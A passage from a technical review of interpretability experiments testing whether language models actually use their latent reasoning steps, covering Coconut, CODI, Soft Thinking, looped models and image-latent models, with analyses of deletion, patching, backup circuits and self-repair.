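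The evidence for other methods from 2026 is less direct. Seddik and Fard (2026), in *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems*, add training losses for four properties of a latent step they call causality, minimality, separability and stability. They report that the resulting steps recover more accuracy when they replace correct written reasoning. This is evidence about what the steps are sufficient for, but a model could pass such a test without needing them in an ordinary run. *MUX* (2026) finds that answer positions attend more to latent steps under its own training method than under CODI on 85.1% of arithmetic problems. This is suggestive at best, because the pause-token control also attends to extra positions it can do without.

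### Dependence without sound reasoning

These methods may make a model depend on its latent steps without making it reason in them. If a mask prevents the answer tokens from attending to the question, deleting the latent steps will lower accuracy even if they contain only a copy of the question. Deletion would also lower the accuracy of a model that used its latent steps to apply a dataset shortcut.

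The objection is right, and some real models come close to the case it describes. The pause-token control that Aswal and colleagues trained on Llama fails at arithmetic without its extra positions, but even with them it did no better than a model that answers directly. CoLaR's arithmetic results look much the same. Dependence is still worth having, because a latent step that the answer doesn't need can't explain the answer, but there must also be evidence of what the step contributes.

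So far the two kinds of evidence come from different models. Cui and colleagues made GPT-2 dependent on its latent steps for ProsQA but didn't test whether it follows edited rules. Jin and colleagues made Coconut follow edited rules more often but don't report testing the retrained models with their latent steps overwritten, so the improvement might come through the direct route. They also note that a model can respond correctly to an edit by using another shortcut.

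Jin and colleagues have already used a suitable combined test. They swapped latent steps between an original puzzle and an edited version to see whether the answer would match the steps or the question. In ordinary Coconut, the answer matched the question almost every time, and swapping all the latent steps changed 2 of 2,430 answers. If the same swap changed most answers in a model trained against bypass, and changed them to the option that the transplanted steps should lead to, the result would be hard to explain by dependence alone.

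## Tests on soft tokens, looped layers and image latents

Coconut and CODI feed a hidden state back as an extra position after the question. Other designs form their hidden steps differently. Soft Thinking mixes the embeddings of several words, looped models run the same layers repeatedly at one position, and some image models use latent steps in place of a helper image. If hidden steps are redundant in these designs too, the way Coconut and CODI are trained can't be the only cause.

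### Soft Thinking

*Soft Thinking* (2025) introduced a method that needs no training. At each reasoning step, an ordinary language model computes the probability of every possible next token. Soft Thinking doesn't choose one of them. It averages their embeddings, weighted by probability, and feeds the result back as the next input:

ẽ_t = Σ p_(t,k) e_k

Here p_(t,k) is the probability of token k at step t, and e_k is its embedding. When the most likely token is the end-of-reasoning marker, the model returns to ordinary text. According to the paper, the mixture lets a model explore several reasoning paths in parallel, which makes it more accurate and shortens its reasoning.

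In the Rex puzzle, suppose the model has reached "Every dax is a" and gives "wug" a probability of 0.9 and "zug" 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, let the embedding of "wug" be (1, 0) and that of "zug" be (0, 1). Ordinary decoding would feed in (1, 0), whereas Soft Thinking feeds in

0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (0.9, 0.1)

The mixture contains a little of "zug" but points in almost the same direction as "wug". The cosine similarity between the mixture and "wug" is 0.994, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles.

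Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether that trace matters in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. At every fiftieth step they ran the network twice, once with the soft token and once with the embedding of its most likely word, keeping everything before that step unchanged. The hidden states from the two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. One reason is that the soft tokens contain little mixture. The mixing weights have an average entropy of 0.18 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), about the same as two words with probabilities of 95.6% and 4.4%. When the weights are spread more evenly, it is often across prepositions or punctuation marks.

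This replacement removes the mixture but keeps the reasoning step. The model still has "wug" and everything else it has worked out, as in a written chain. The experiment therefore shows that the alternatives in the mixture are redundant, but it doesn't test whether the step itself is. Testing that would require deleting the step or replacing it with a token from another problem. The experiment also compares hidden states rather than final answers, and a small difference at one step could change a close choice later. Unlike zeros and strong noise, the replacement is a familiar input because it is an ordinary word, and *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) points out that a weighted average of embeddings stays within the model's usual input space.

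Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also gave equal weight to the 3, 10 or 15 most likely words. The middle layers still processed the mixture much like the single most likely word, which fits the tendency of pretrained networks to strongly favor one word. But on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 97.1% with ordinary words to 94.0% with equal mixtures of three, and its reasoning grew from about 4,300 tokens to 5,400. Small differences at each step can apparently add up. With the usual weights, accuracy was 96.5% to 96.8%, so these runs didn't reproduce the gain that *Soft Thinking* reported. Their reasoning was 2% shorter than with ordinary words, and 6% to 7% shorter when a rule stopped it once the model was confident.

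### How looped models reuse their layers

A looped model, also called a depth-recurrent model, sends each position through the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. The 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn has two layers that run once at the start, a block of four that repeats, and two that run once at the end. With 16 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers, although the model stores only eight. Ouro repeats all its layers. Its 2.6-billion-parameter version runs its 48 layers four times.

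*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) explains that looping layers leaves the sequence length unchanged, whereas Coconut adds positions. Researchers therefore have no latent position to delete, but they can run fewer loops or alter the state that one loop passes to the next.

Every loop applies the same function, so skipping the second of 16 loops at every position gives the same state as stopping after 15. A particular loop therefore can't be tested by skipping it, unlike a latent step in Coconut.

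### Running fewer loops

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of loops while Huginn answered GSM8K problems without writing out its reasoning. Huginn solved 3.1% with 4 loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.9% with 128. With written reasoning and 64 loops, it solved 24.9% under strict scoring and 38.1% under more flexible scoring. The extra loops look almost entirely redundant, but Huginn solves so few of these problems without written reasoning, at any number of loops, that running fewer could not lower its accuracy much. Lack of practice with different numbers of loops is less likely to explain these results than lack of practice with deleted steps is to explain Coconut's deletion tests, because Huginn was trained with a random number of loops.

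Lu and colleagues also looked for intermediate results in short problems such as 2 × 3 + 1. If the model worked step by step, the 6 should become readable before the 7. In the 67 problems they analysed, both numbers rise in the rankings during the first few loops, but the final answer ranks higher. In most examples the order reverses around the sixth loop, and the researchers don't explain why. They conclude that there is little evidence of a latent chain of thought in Huginn, though they read the states without intervening on them.

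*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) recorded the most likely token after every loop in eight looped models. In six of them, 76% to 89% of the answer tokens don't change after the first loop. In Huginn, only 33% of tokens are final after one loop, and it takes 8 to 11 of the 16 loops for 90% to become final.

These percentages count individual tokens, and an answer can contain many. Most tokens are probably easy to predict from the preceding text, but the few that need more loops may include the numbers that matter. If 89% of tokens are final after one loop and the exceptions are independent, all the tokens in a run of twenty would be final after one loop only about 10% of the time.

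Later loops can also be useful after the answer seems to have settled. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) studies a looped model that reads a story and chooses between options. On one task, the model's answer settles after little more than one of its four passes on average. On another, tracking eight swaps, running the loop for twice as long as usual improves the results. For most of the problems that improve, the model's answer hadn't yet changed by the usual stopping point, so a rule that continues only while the answer is changing loses nearly all the gain. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's suggestion of stopping latent reasoning once the answer is stable could have the same problem.

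In some looped models, the last loops are redundant for a mathematical reason. Let G be one pass through the block for a given text. If the state reaches a fixed point h*, then

G(h*) = h*

and any further pass returns the same state, so skipping it can't change the output. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) states this formally and notes that it places no constraint on the states before the fixed point. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that Huginn and two other models converge quickly, while the Ouro version with 1.4 billion parameters keeps drifting. If Huginn gives the same answer with 128 loops as with 64, that may show only that it has converged. It doesn't show that the model could have done without the loops that got it there.

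### Changing the state between loops

What happens when researchers disturb a loop depends on how the question gets into it. Olszowiec and colleagues distinguish two types:

carry loop: h_(t+1) = f(h_t)

re-read loop: h_(t+1) = f(h_t, e)

A carry loop such as Ouro's takes in the question once, and after that the question is held only in the state. In a re-read loop such as Huginn's, the state starts as random noise and the encoded question, e, is supplied again at every iteration.

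Olszowiec and colleagues added noise to the starting state. Noise four times as long as the state reduced every carry model to broken or unrelated text, while noise fifty times as long left the re-read models largely unaffected. This difference is little evidence of how much either type needs its loops, because a carry model's starting state is the question, and strong noise destroys it. A re-read model starts from noise anyway and can recover the question from the next copy.

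Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, took three pairs of prompts that differ in one word and, from a chosen loop onwards, replaced Huginn's copy of the question with the other prompt in the pair. The output switched to the other prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the swap began at loop 12 of 16, so the last few loops could work out the new answer regardless of what the earlier ones had computed. But when Wang and Reid weakened the copy to a quarter of its strength or less for only the last four loops, none of eight prompts produced its usual next token. For short prompts like these, the results of the earlier loops can be replaced, but the later loops still need the question. A problem that required all 16 loops in sequence might behave differently.

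In Ouro, each loop tends to reconstruct content that researchers have altered, so they have to repeat the change in every remaining loop for it to last. If they changed only one loop, they might wrongly conclude that the content had no effect. Zeroing a single latent step in Coconut carries the same risk.

The clearest evidence that looped models use their hidden states comes from tasks with long chains of facts. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) tests a model with six loops on chains of ten links. It replaces part of the state at the start of one loop with the corresponding part from another chain. After a replacement in any of the first four loops, the answer read out at loop 5 follows the other chain in 77.3% to 97.9% of cases. Replacing random directions has this effect far less often, except in the first loop, where it does so about half the time.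 A replacement that represents the same entity mostly leaves the answer unchanged.

This matches the value-swapping result for CODI on arithmetic. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) reports a similar effect in another looped model. After the researchers transplanted a state, 47 of 64 answers matched the transplanted state and 8 matched the original.

### Replacing image latents

Some models that answer questions about images use latent steps between stretches of text, often 6 to 12 in a row, much as a person might zoom in on part of a photograph to find a small detail. Training usually moves these steps towards the embedding of a real helper image, most often a crop of the relevant part of the picture.

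*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* tests four such models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the latent steps with ones from an unrelated image, with random noise or with zeros, or skipped them. These are the accuracies on V*, a set of 191 questions about fine visual details:

| Latent steps | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 63 | 80 | 72 | 82 |
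| From an unrelated image | 61 | 81 | 71 | 79 |
| Random noise | 60 | 81 | 70 | 80 |
| Zeros | 65 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| None | 46 | 81 | 71 | 78 |

Accuracy never drops by more than four points, or about eight questions, except with ILVR, which loses 17 points without any latent steps. But ILVR scores 65% when the steps contain only zeros, so its accuracy seems to depend more on having the positions than on their content. Unfamiliar replacements can also be misleading, as with an early version of Monet. On GQA, a set of questions that take several reasoning steps, its accuracy falls from 70.2% to between 33% and 42% with noise, zeros or no steps, but is 69.8% with steps from an unrelated image.

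Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, set every latent step in Monet to the same vector for all questions. Monet's accuracy on V* rose slightly, from 82.7% to 83.3%, and fell by a point or less on two other benchmarks. The base model, without Monet's training, scores 76.4% on V*. Monet therefore keeps its gain over the base model when its latent steps contain nothing about the image, much as Coconut keeps its gain on ProsQA when its latent steps are deleted.

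They also tested Mirage, an image model trained for a navigation task. It scored 77.0% with its own latent steps, 77.2% with a constant in their place, and 76.2% with noise matching the mean and spread of the originals. Vectors close to zero lowered its score to 35.5%, but the model also started repeating itself, so the drop seems to come from a breakdown rather than a loss of useful information.

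### Unused steps and empty steps

Changing an image model's latent steps might not change its answer, either because the model ignores them or because they never contained anything useful. Li and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation in Monet, LVR and Mirage, where latent steps at the same position are very similar even for unrelated questions. A model given Monet's latent steps without the image answered 30 questions about the relevant region less accurately than one that guessed from the text.

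To test the first explanation, *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* supplies latent steps made from the correct helper image. On questions from the dataset that provided most of the models' training material, LanteRn's accuracy stays at 83%, Monet's rises from 83% to 86%, and LVR's rises from 73% to 77%, though LVR gets 78% with no latent steps. Even good latent steps help these models little, because the helper image is usually a crop of a picture they already receive. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) describes the original image as a parallel route to the answer.

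LanteRn learned to use the latent steps when researchers blanked out the relevant part of the picture during training. It then scored 75% with steps from the correct crop and about 60% with uninformative steps.

A puzzle with Tetris-like shapes separates the two explanations more clearly. The model sees a shape and a rotated copy, and must choose which of four options shows a third shape rotated the same way. After training on these puzzles, LanteRn scores 86% with latent steps made from the correct helper picture and 25%, the same as guessing, with latent steps set to zero. With its own latent steps it scores 33%, about the same as a version trained with pause tokens. So the model can use good latent steps but can't produce them. If researchers had only tested replacing its own steps with ones from a random helper picture, they would have seen accuracy fall from 33% to 30% and might have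 concluded that the model ignores its latent steps.

Comparisons with written reasoning are harder for image models because they write text around their latent steps, and that text may include the answer. When *Mental Imagery That Matters* (2026) removes the text between blocks of latent steps, it therefore keeps a closing sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is B."

Li and colleagues made a less even comparison. They trained a model to describe the helper images in words, then had another model rewrite those descriptions so that they led to a wrong conclusion. Accuracy on V* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%, so the model clearly follows its text. However, a deliberately misleading description is a much harsher intervention than a constant vector.

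### Which tests and findings transfer

The bypass explanation applies best to image latents, because an image model can attend to the picture just as Coconut can attend to the question. It applies only partly to loops that re-read the question, because that information still has to pass through the remaining loops before it reaches the answer. There is no comparable result for Soft Thinking yet, because the replacement experiment left the reasoning steps in place.

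Some tests have no direct equivalent in Coconut or CODI. The latent vectors in these models aren't mixtures of word embeddings, so replacing one with its most likely word would change much more than it does in Soft Thinking. There is also no known correct vector to supply, unlike in tests with a helper image, so it is harder to tell whether a Coconut model ignores a latent step or would use a better vector if given one. The pause-token control has no exact counterpart in a looped model, because looping adds no positions for such tokens to fill.

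Models that add latent positions also differ from one another. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) replaces a model's normal latent steps with adversarial ones while keeping the original question. CoLaR, which compresses groups of written tokens into latent steps, falls from 27.3% to 1.0%, while RoT, another latent reasoning method, falls only from 24.3% to 23.7%. The study finds little effect in image models. A model's general design is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs its latent steps.

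## What redundancy shows about where computation happens

Researchers offer several explanations for the redundancy of latent steps, which place the computation in different parts of the network. Zhang et al. describe latent steps as placeholders that add at most a weak bias while the base model does the reasoning. Rizvi-Martel et al. and Cui et al. argue that on ProsQA the model gets its answer from the question and doesn't need the latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the redundancy to training. Aswal et al. suggest that several circuits (groups of components that together carry out a computation) may each be able to produce the answer. They also argue that latent steps influence answers to varying degrees, so the labels "used" and "unused" are too crude.

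Some of these explanations can be true at the same time. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's explanation is about how the network became accurate, while the others are about what it does with a given question. If Coconut's curriculum taught GPT-2 to solve ProsQA puzzles while it processes the question, then the benefit came from training and the answer was also ready before the first latent step. Comparing three ways of answering with the same weights supports the training explanation on logic puzzles, but it doesn't show where the computation happens.

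### Are the steps placeholders?

Zhang and colleagues reason that if latent steps encode the model's reasoning, targeted changes to them should change its output. The changes they tried mostly didn't, so they conclude that the steps are placeholders. That conclusion follows only if the model has no other way to reach the same answer. It is also wrong as a general claim, because replacing a stored 16 with a 20 in CODI's latent steps can change the model's answer to an arithmetic problem to the one you would get by using 20.

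The claim is more plausible for ProsQA, where Aswal and colleagues found that the latent steps barely change from one to the next. They tried to predict each latent vector from earlier ones with a linear rule, a small neural network, and a copy of the previous vector. For Coconut, CODI and the pause-token control on GPT-2, neither the linear rule nor the network does much better than the copy. Copying fails for mixed-stage Coconut, which needs its latent steps for some puzzles. On arithmetic, copying works well only for the pause-token control, and the neural network predicts best for the other three models.

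Near-identical vectors at every step are hard to reconcile with a search that advances one rule at a time. But each step may still repeat information about its puzzle, possibly the answer, because copying the previous vector can beat a general average only if the vectors differ between puzzles and keep those differences from step to step. When Aswal and colleagues looked only at the small set of directions to which the loss is most sensitive, the neural network predicted better than copying, even on ProsQA. The vectors therefore still change in these directions, although removing those directions doesn't lower accuracy.

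The pause-token control shows that static steps aren't necessarily useless. Its vectors also barely change on arithmetic, yet patching them into another problem restores 43% of the original behavior on GPT-2.

### Was the answer ready before the latent steps?

This explanation fits ProsQA best. Fine-tuned models choose the right option without latent steps, the target is readable from the start, and patching the question restores most of the original behavior. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues note that their experiments concern latent steps that occupy their own positions, and that a model may have learned to carry out equivalent steps inside its layers. An early answer could therefore come from reasoning through several rules or from a dataset shortcut. The shortcut is the likelier source of many of GPT-2's answers, because Coconut usually keeps its old answer when researchers edit the puzzle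 to make the other option correct.

On arithmetic, the explanation applies to only some of the answers. GPT-2 with Coconut solves 35.7% of GSM8K with its latent steps and 7.7% without them, so at most 22% of its correct answers stay correct when the steps are deleted. For CODI, the limit is 61% on GPT-2 and 53% on Llama. The true shares could be lower, because a model may solve some problems without latent steps that it gets wrong with them.

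### Two circuits that give the same answer

An unchanged answer after deletion could also mean that the latent steps compute the answer and another circuit computes it too. Take the puzzle about whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. Suppose one circuit looks for a route from Rex to blicket while the model processes the question, and another does so during the latent steps. Each outputs 1 if it finds a route and 0 if it doesn't. The model answers "blicket" if at least one output is 1, and "gorple" otherwise. With Q for the question circuit's output and L for the latent circuit's, the model answers "blicket" when

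1 − (1 − Q)(1 − L) = 1

Removing a circuit sets its output to 0. In a partner puzzle, Rex is a gorple and neither circuit finds a route to blicket. The last column shows the answers of a different model, in which the latent steps are idle and only Q affects the answer.

| Run | Q | L | Two circuits | Idle latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle | 1 | 1 | blicket | blicket |
| Latent circuit removed | 1 | 0 | blicket | blicket |
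| Question circuit removed | 0 | 1 | blicket | gorple |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | gorple | gorple |
| Partner puzzle | 0 | 0 | gorple | gorple |
| Partner puzzle with the original latent steps | 0 | 1 | blicket | gorple |

Removing the latent circuit changes nothing in either model, so this test can't distinguish a duplicate circuit from an idle one. Removing the question circuit gives different results in the two models, and so does patching the original latent steps into the partner puzzle. In the model with two circuits, removing either circuit alone has no effect, even though together they account for the whole answer.

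Real networks add up contributions of different strengths, and this makes patching harder to interpret. Call the score for "blicket" minus the score for "gorple" the margin. Suppose the question circuit contributes 3 to the margin and the latent circuit contributes 1, with the signs reversed for the partner puzzle. The original margin is 4, and either circuit alone keeps it positive. But patching the original latent steps into the partner puzzle gives

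−3 + 1 = −2

so the model still answers "gorple". A count of changed answers would miss the latent circuit. A measure based on probabilities would not. The probability of "blicket" rises from 1.8% to 11.9%, and the recovery, calculated from the Kullback–Leibler divergence as in causal tracing, is about 48%. If the latent circuit contributed only 0.1, recovery would be about 6%.

### Why the example fits arithmetic better than ProsQA

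Patching all the latent steps recovers almost nothing for GPT-2 on ProsQA. In the example, even a latent circuit with a third of the question circuit's strength recovers nearly half of the original behavior. The near-zero result therefore weakens the idea that Coconut's latent steps solve the puzzle a second time and that the model uses both solutions. It also weakens the idea that the model usually gets its answer from the latent steps and uses the question only as a backup, because patching in latent steps from an ordinary run would then recover the answer.

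The partner puzzles have different names, though, which the latent steps would also have to supply. Jin and colleagues' swaps between a puzzle and its edited version avoid this problem, and almost no answers changed. But counting changed answers would miss a weaker second circuit. Coconut also often gives the edited puzzle its old answer, so many of the swapped steps may have favoured the same option as the originals. The two experiments agree despite having different weaknesses, which makes a strong latent circuit on ProsQA unlikely.

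Both could miss a backup in which the latent steps contain the answer but the model uses them at the answer position only when it can't get the answer from the question. The question is fully available in the partner puzzle, so the model would ignore the patched steps. Entity probing is consistent with this, because the target is the most probable entity at the latent positions too. Ruling it out would require hiding the question from the answer position in a trained Coconut model and checking whether the model still gives the same answer.

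On arithmetic, a model can get some correct answers from either the question or the latent steps without the other. CODI on Llama still solves roughly a quarter to a third of GSM8K problems when its latent steps are removed or replaced with average ones. When the numbers in the question were blurred instead, the original latent steps were enough for some correct answers. Patching results for GPT-2 with Coconut also support this, with 69% recovery from the latent steps and 52% from the question.

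Even so, most of these answers can't be strictly overdetermined, because the model gets so many of them wrong without the latent steps. The routes seem to overlap on some problems and depend on each other on the rest, as in Walt's problem. We can't tell from total scores which problems fall into which group. To find out, researchers would have to block each route separately on the same problems and count how many the model answers correctly both times.

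### Networks that compensate for damage

In real networks, unlike in the example's two circuits, removing one component can change what the others contribute, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. To remove an attention layer, they replaced its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer than it had in the intact network.

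McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the most likely word. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer is removed, including the consequences for later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removal can also disrupt whatever depends on the layer. This suggests that later layers compensated for the loss. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so it hadn't learned to compensate by training with missing parts. The compensation was partial on average, and they concede that the name "Hydra effect" is not quite accurate.

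Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured a case close to the two-circuit example in GPT-2 small, the network behind many Coconut experiments. When the model completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads normally help to write "Mary". Removing them changes the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

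They also prove that measurements of single components in an intact network can't always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Both can have the same activity and no effect when removed alone. Their remedy is to measure component u twice, once with the main set S in place and once after removing it:

growth(u) = effect of removing u after S is gone − effect of removing u with S present

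In the Rex example, let S be the latent circuit and u the question circuit. If both circuits are active, removing u has no effect while S is present but changes the answer after S is removed, so the growth is 1. If the latent steps are idle, removing u changes the answer whether or not S is present, so the growth is 0.

Ranking heads by growth places a backup head above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best measure taken from the intact network. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, the figure for growth fell to about 40%, worse than chance. The response therefore depends on which heads are removed and isn't a general reaction to damage.

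### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They studied true-or-false judgments in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the signal that separates true from false. The researchers varied the strength of this signal, λ, from its normal value of 1 through 0 to −1, where it favours the opposite answer. They then measured how much other components contributed to the judgment:

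E(λ) = own + γλ

Most of the components followed a straight line as λ fell, whereas a component that switched on after damage would stay flat and then rise once λ fell far enough. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope γ clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. The researchers call a component with a negative slope a counterweight. It already opposes the main signal in the intact model, and weakening the signal reduces this opposition, which looks like repair.

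Both groups tested the circuit that completes "Mary", and their results conflict. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads there, of which seven followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that neither account is complete. It separates the response of other components from the release of heads that normally suppress copying. When ten heads are removed from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the response of other components accounts for 0.51 of the 0.97 points of repair. When twenty or more are removed, that response is at least twice as large as the release.

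None of these experiments involved latent steps, and heads within one pass may not behave like positions in a sequence. But the same limit on inference applies to latent steps. On either account, the network produces its answer differently after a removal, so the drop in performance can understate how much the removed part contributed beforehand. However, self-repair is a poor explanation for the ProsQA results. If Coconut's latent steps normally supplied the answer and other components replaced them only after deletion, patching should have revealed the answer in the steps.

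### Interventions that change what they measure

Written reasoning raises a related problem. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on sums of two three-digit numbers. The researchers wrote 256 reasoning chains in one format, then changed a number in one step and checked whether the model's next result reflected the change. For 111 + 435, the chain reaches 511 and should then compute 511 + 30. If the researchers change this to 611 + 30, a model that relies on the written number should continue with 641.

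On average, the next result reflected the changed number 39.3% of the time. Even at a step where the model only had to copy the finished sum, it gave the original sum about half the time. This would usually suggest that the model often ignores its written steps. Kang and colleagues considered another possibility, that the model normally relies on the steps but stops when one looks wrong.

To test this, they froze the attention weights, using weights from 20 other problems with no errors, so that the model couldn't shift its attention away from the altered number. At the step that adds the tens, the model then followed the changed number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when attention was free to adjust. Freezing weights taken from altered problems gave 14.7%, so freezing alone doesn't explain the increase. Replacing the number in layers 5 to 19 mostly changed the result, while replacing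 it in earlier or later layers mostly didn't.

In the example, the correct 511 is still in the text just before the altered 611, which suggests that a model with free attention can take the number from there without recognising the tampering. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) edited the first half of models' reasoning and asked them to report changes, and their accuracy was usually not significantly above chance. An attention shift may be only a local response to inconsistent numbers. The frozen-attention result also comes mainly from one step of one simple task, with weaker effects at most other steps.

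A model can compensate for a changed latent step in a similar way. If researchers overwrite the step that represents Walt's 28, the answer position can attend more to the question or to an earlier latent step, making the overwritten step appear less important than it was. Repeating the test with attention frozen at its normal values would show how much of the redundancy comes from this adjustment. The adjustment probably matters more for arithmetic than for ProsQA, where GPT-2 with Coconut or CODI pays little attention to its latent steps even in an undisturbed run.

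Freezing attention isn't neutral either, since it makes the model combine an unusual input with attention weights computed for a different one. Interventions can also err in the opposite direction, making a step appear to matter only because of the test. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing an ordinarily unimportant representation activated a dormant pathway and altered the output.

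### Content and position

A latent step consists of an input vector and the position where the network processes it. Even if the vector contains nothing useful, the network can compute at that position. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman studied this possibility in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) using filler tokens, which carry no meaning of their own. Kang and colleagues summarise the result as suggesting that the benefit of a longer output may come partly from the extra computation rather than the words.

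Newer evidence comes from the pause-token control in small models. The pause-token inputs are the same for every problem, but patching on arithmetic showed that the states at those positions carry information about the specific problem.

Swapping the control's input vectors between problems would change nothing, because each learned token would be replaced with an identical one. This is true even of the Llama version, which loses 23 points of arithmetic accuracy when the positions are removed. A harmless swap can therefore show that the input vectors are interchangeable, but not that the positions do nothing. This is another reason to doubt that Coconut's latent steps do nothing just because swapping them between exam questions barely changes its accuracy.

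Extra positions may also matter simply because the model was trained with them, even if they compute nothing useful. Llama with Coconut scores 12.1% on GSM8K when Aswal and colleagues delete its latent steps, but 29.9% when Dilgren and Wiegreffe replace them with average vectors. The models come from separate training runs, so the comparison is rough. A Llama trained to answer directly scores 30.1%, so the filled positions seem to restore the format in which the model can answer, without making it more accurate than a direct-answer model.

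Experiments on written reasoning have the same difficulty. *Why2Speak* (2026) tests models that decide whether to intervene in a situation. It compares their full reasoning, reasoning cut off halfway, and reasoning with the second half replaced by neutral text of the same length. Cutting the text removes both its content and the space it occupied, while replacing it removes only the content. With this control, the content has a measurable but modest influence on the decision.

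### What swaps, zeros and noise remove

These tests remove different things, so their results can disagree even if all of them are correct. Deleting a latent step removes both its content and its position. Replacing it with an average vector removes only the content specific to the problem, while very strong noise comes close to deletion. In the GPT-2 and Llama models trained with Coconut and CODI, arithmetic accuracy is 2 to 9 points lower with noise than with average vectors, although the two tests used separately trained models.

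How much content a replacement removes also varies, and Ahmad and colleagues give a formula for it. Suppose a feature has the value a in the original problem and a′ in a partner problem with the other answer. Let m be the midpoint between them and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the feature to v leaves a signal of strength

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where 1 is the normal strength, 0 means no preference between the answers, and −1 fully favours the other answer. If a is 2 and a′ is 8, then m is 5 and Δ is 6. Replacing the feature with the average, 5, gives a λ of 0, as intended. Replacing it with zero gives 10/6, or about 1.7, which makes the original signal stronger.

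Setting a latent vector to zero thus does not always remove its information. If the vector worked this way, zeroing it could reinforce the answer and so leave it unchanged. A vector swapped in from another problem keeps the strength it had there, and λ may stay close to 1 if both problems have the same answer. This is a particular risk on PrOntoQA, where about half of random swaps pair problems with the same label if the labels are balanced. The formula comes from single features in other models, and the straight-line law behind it holds only for λ between −1 and 1, so it explains why results can mislead but cannot be used to correct any particular score.

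### Is influence a matter of degree?

Aswal and colleagues are right that latent steps can have some influence even when the answer doesn't change. On ProsQA, the model is often so confident that a large change in the margin barely changes the probability. If latent steps raised the margin from 5 to 8, the probability of the right option would rise from 99.3% to 99.97%, and the answer would stay the same. The same increase could turn a wrong answer into a right one on a puzzle where the question circuit leaves the margin slightly negative. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that latent steps may help in this way when the right answer starts with a lower probability.

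Almost any connected part of a network has some influence if researchers push it hard enough. Part of the evidence for graded influence on ProsQA comes from amplifying selected directions in the latent steps by up to 100 times. For written reasoning, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) distinguishes features that an answer depends on from features that can merely steer it. Amplification shows that latent steps can steer ProsQA answers, but it doesn't show that the answers depend on them.

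Influence by degree is therefore best treated as a quantity to measure at normal strength, and it is compatible with the other explanations. Reporting the change in the margin on each puzzle would be more informative than reporting a flip rate or an average probability. Aswal and colleagues also acknowledge that several mechanisms may explain the same intervention result.

### Tests that separate the explanations

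Deletion gives the same result for three of the four possibilities in the table below, so it needs to be combined with other tests. A swap should use problems with different answers. Patching should cover the states inside the network as well as the input vectors. The last test stops the answer position from attending to the question but lets the latent steps attend to the question as usual.

| Role of the latent steps | Delete the steps | Swap their input vectors | Patch their states into a partner problem | Hide the question from the answer position |
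|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | No change | No change | No recovery | Answer lost |
| Computing at positions with uninformative inputs | Answer may change | No change | Some recovery | Answer may survive |
| Active second circuit | No change | Margin shrinks | Some recovery | Answer survives |
| Backup read only when the question is hidden | No change | No change | No recovery | Answer survives |

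These results are expected in simple cases. A model that combines the routes, as CODI seems to do on arithmetic, will give results between those in the rows. A model that had already computed the answer and copied it into its latent steps would give the same results as one with a second circuit, or as one with a backup if the answer position normally ignored the copy. To distinguish copying from a second calculation, researchers would have to find intermediate results in the latent steps and change them, as the value-swapping experiment did on arithmetic. Testing the training explanation requires separately comparing models that had the same training but answer with and without latent steps.

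The last column is missing for ProsQA. Hiding the whole question would also hide the names of the two options, and the model might fail for that reason alone. A fairer test would let the answer position attend to the names but blur the rules connecting them, for instance by averaging over puzzles with the same names and different links. Researchers could then remove the latent steps as well and see whether the damage grows, as Gong and colleagues did with attention heads. If the model still answered correctly with the rules blurred, and failed only when the latent steps were also removed, the steps would contain a working solution that deleting them alone can't reveal.
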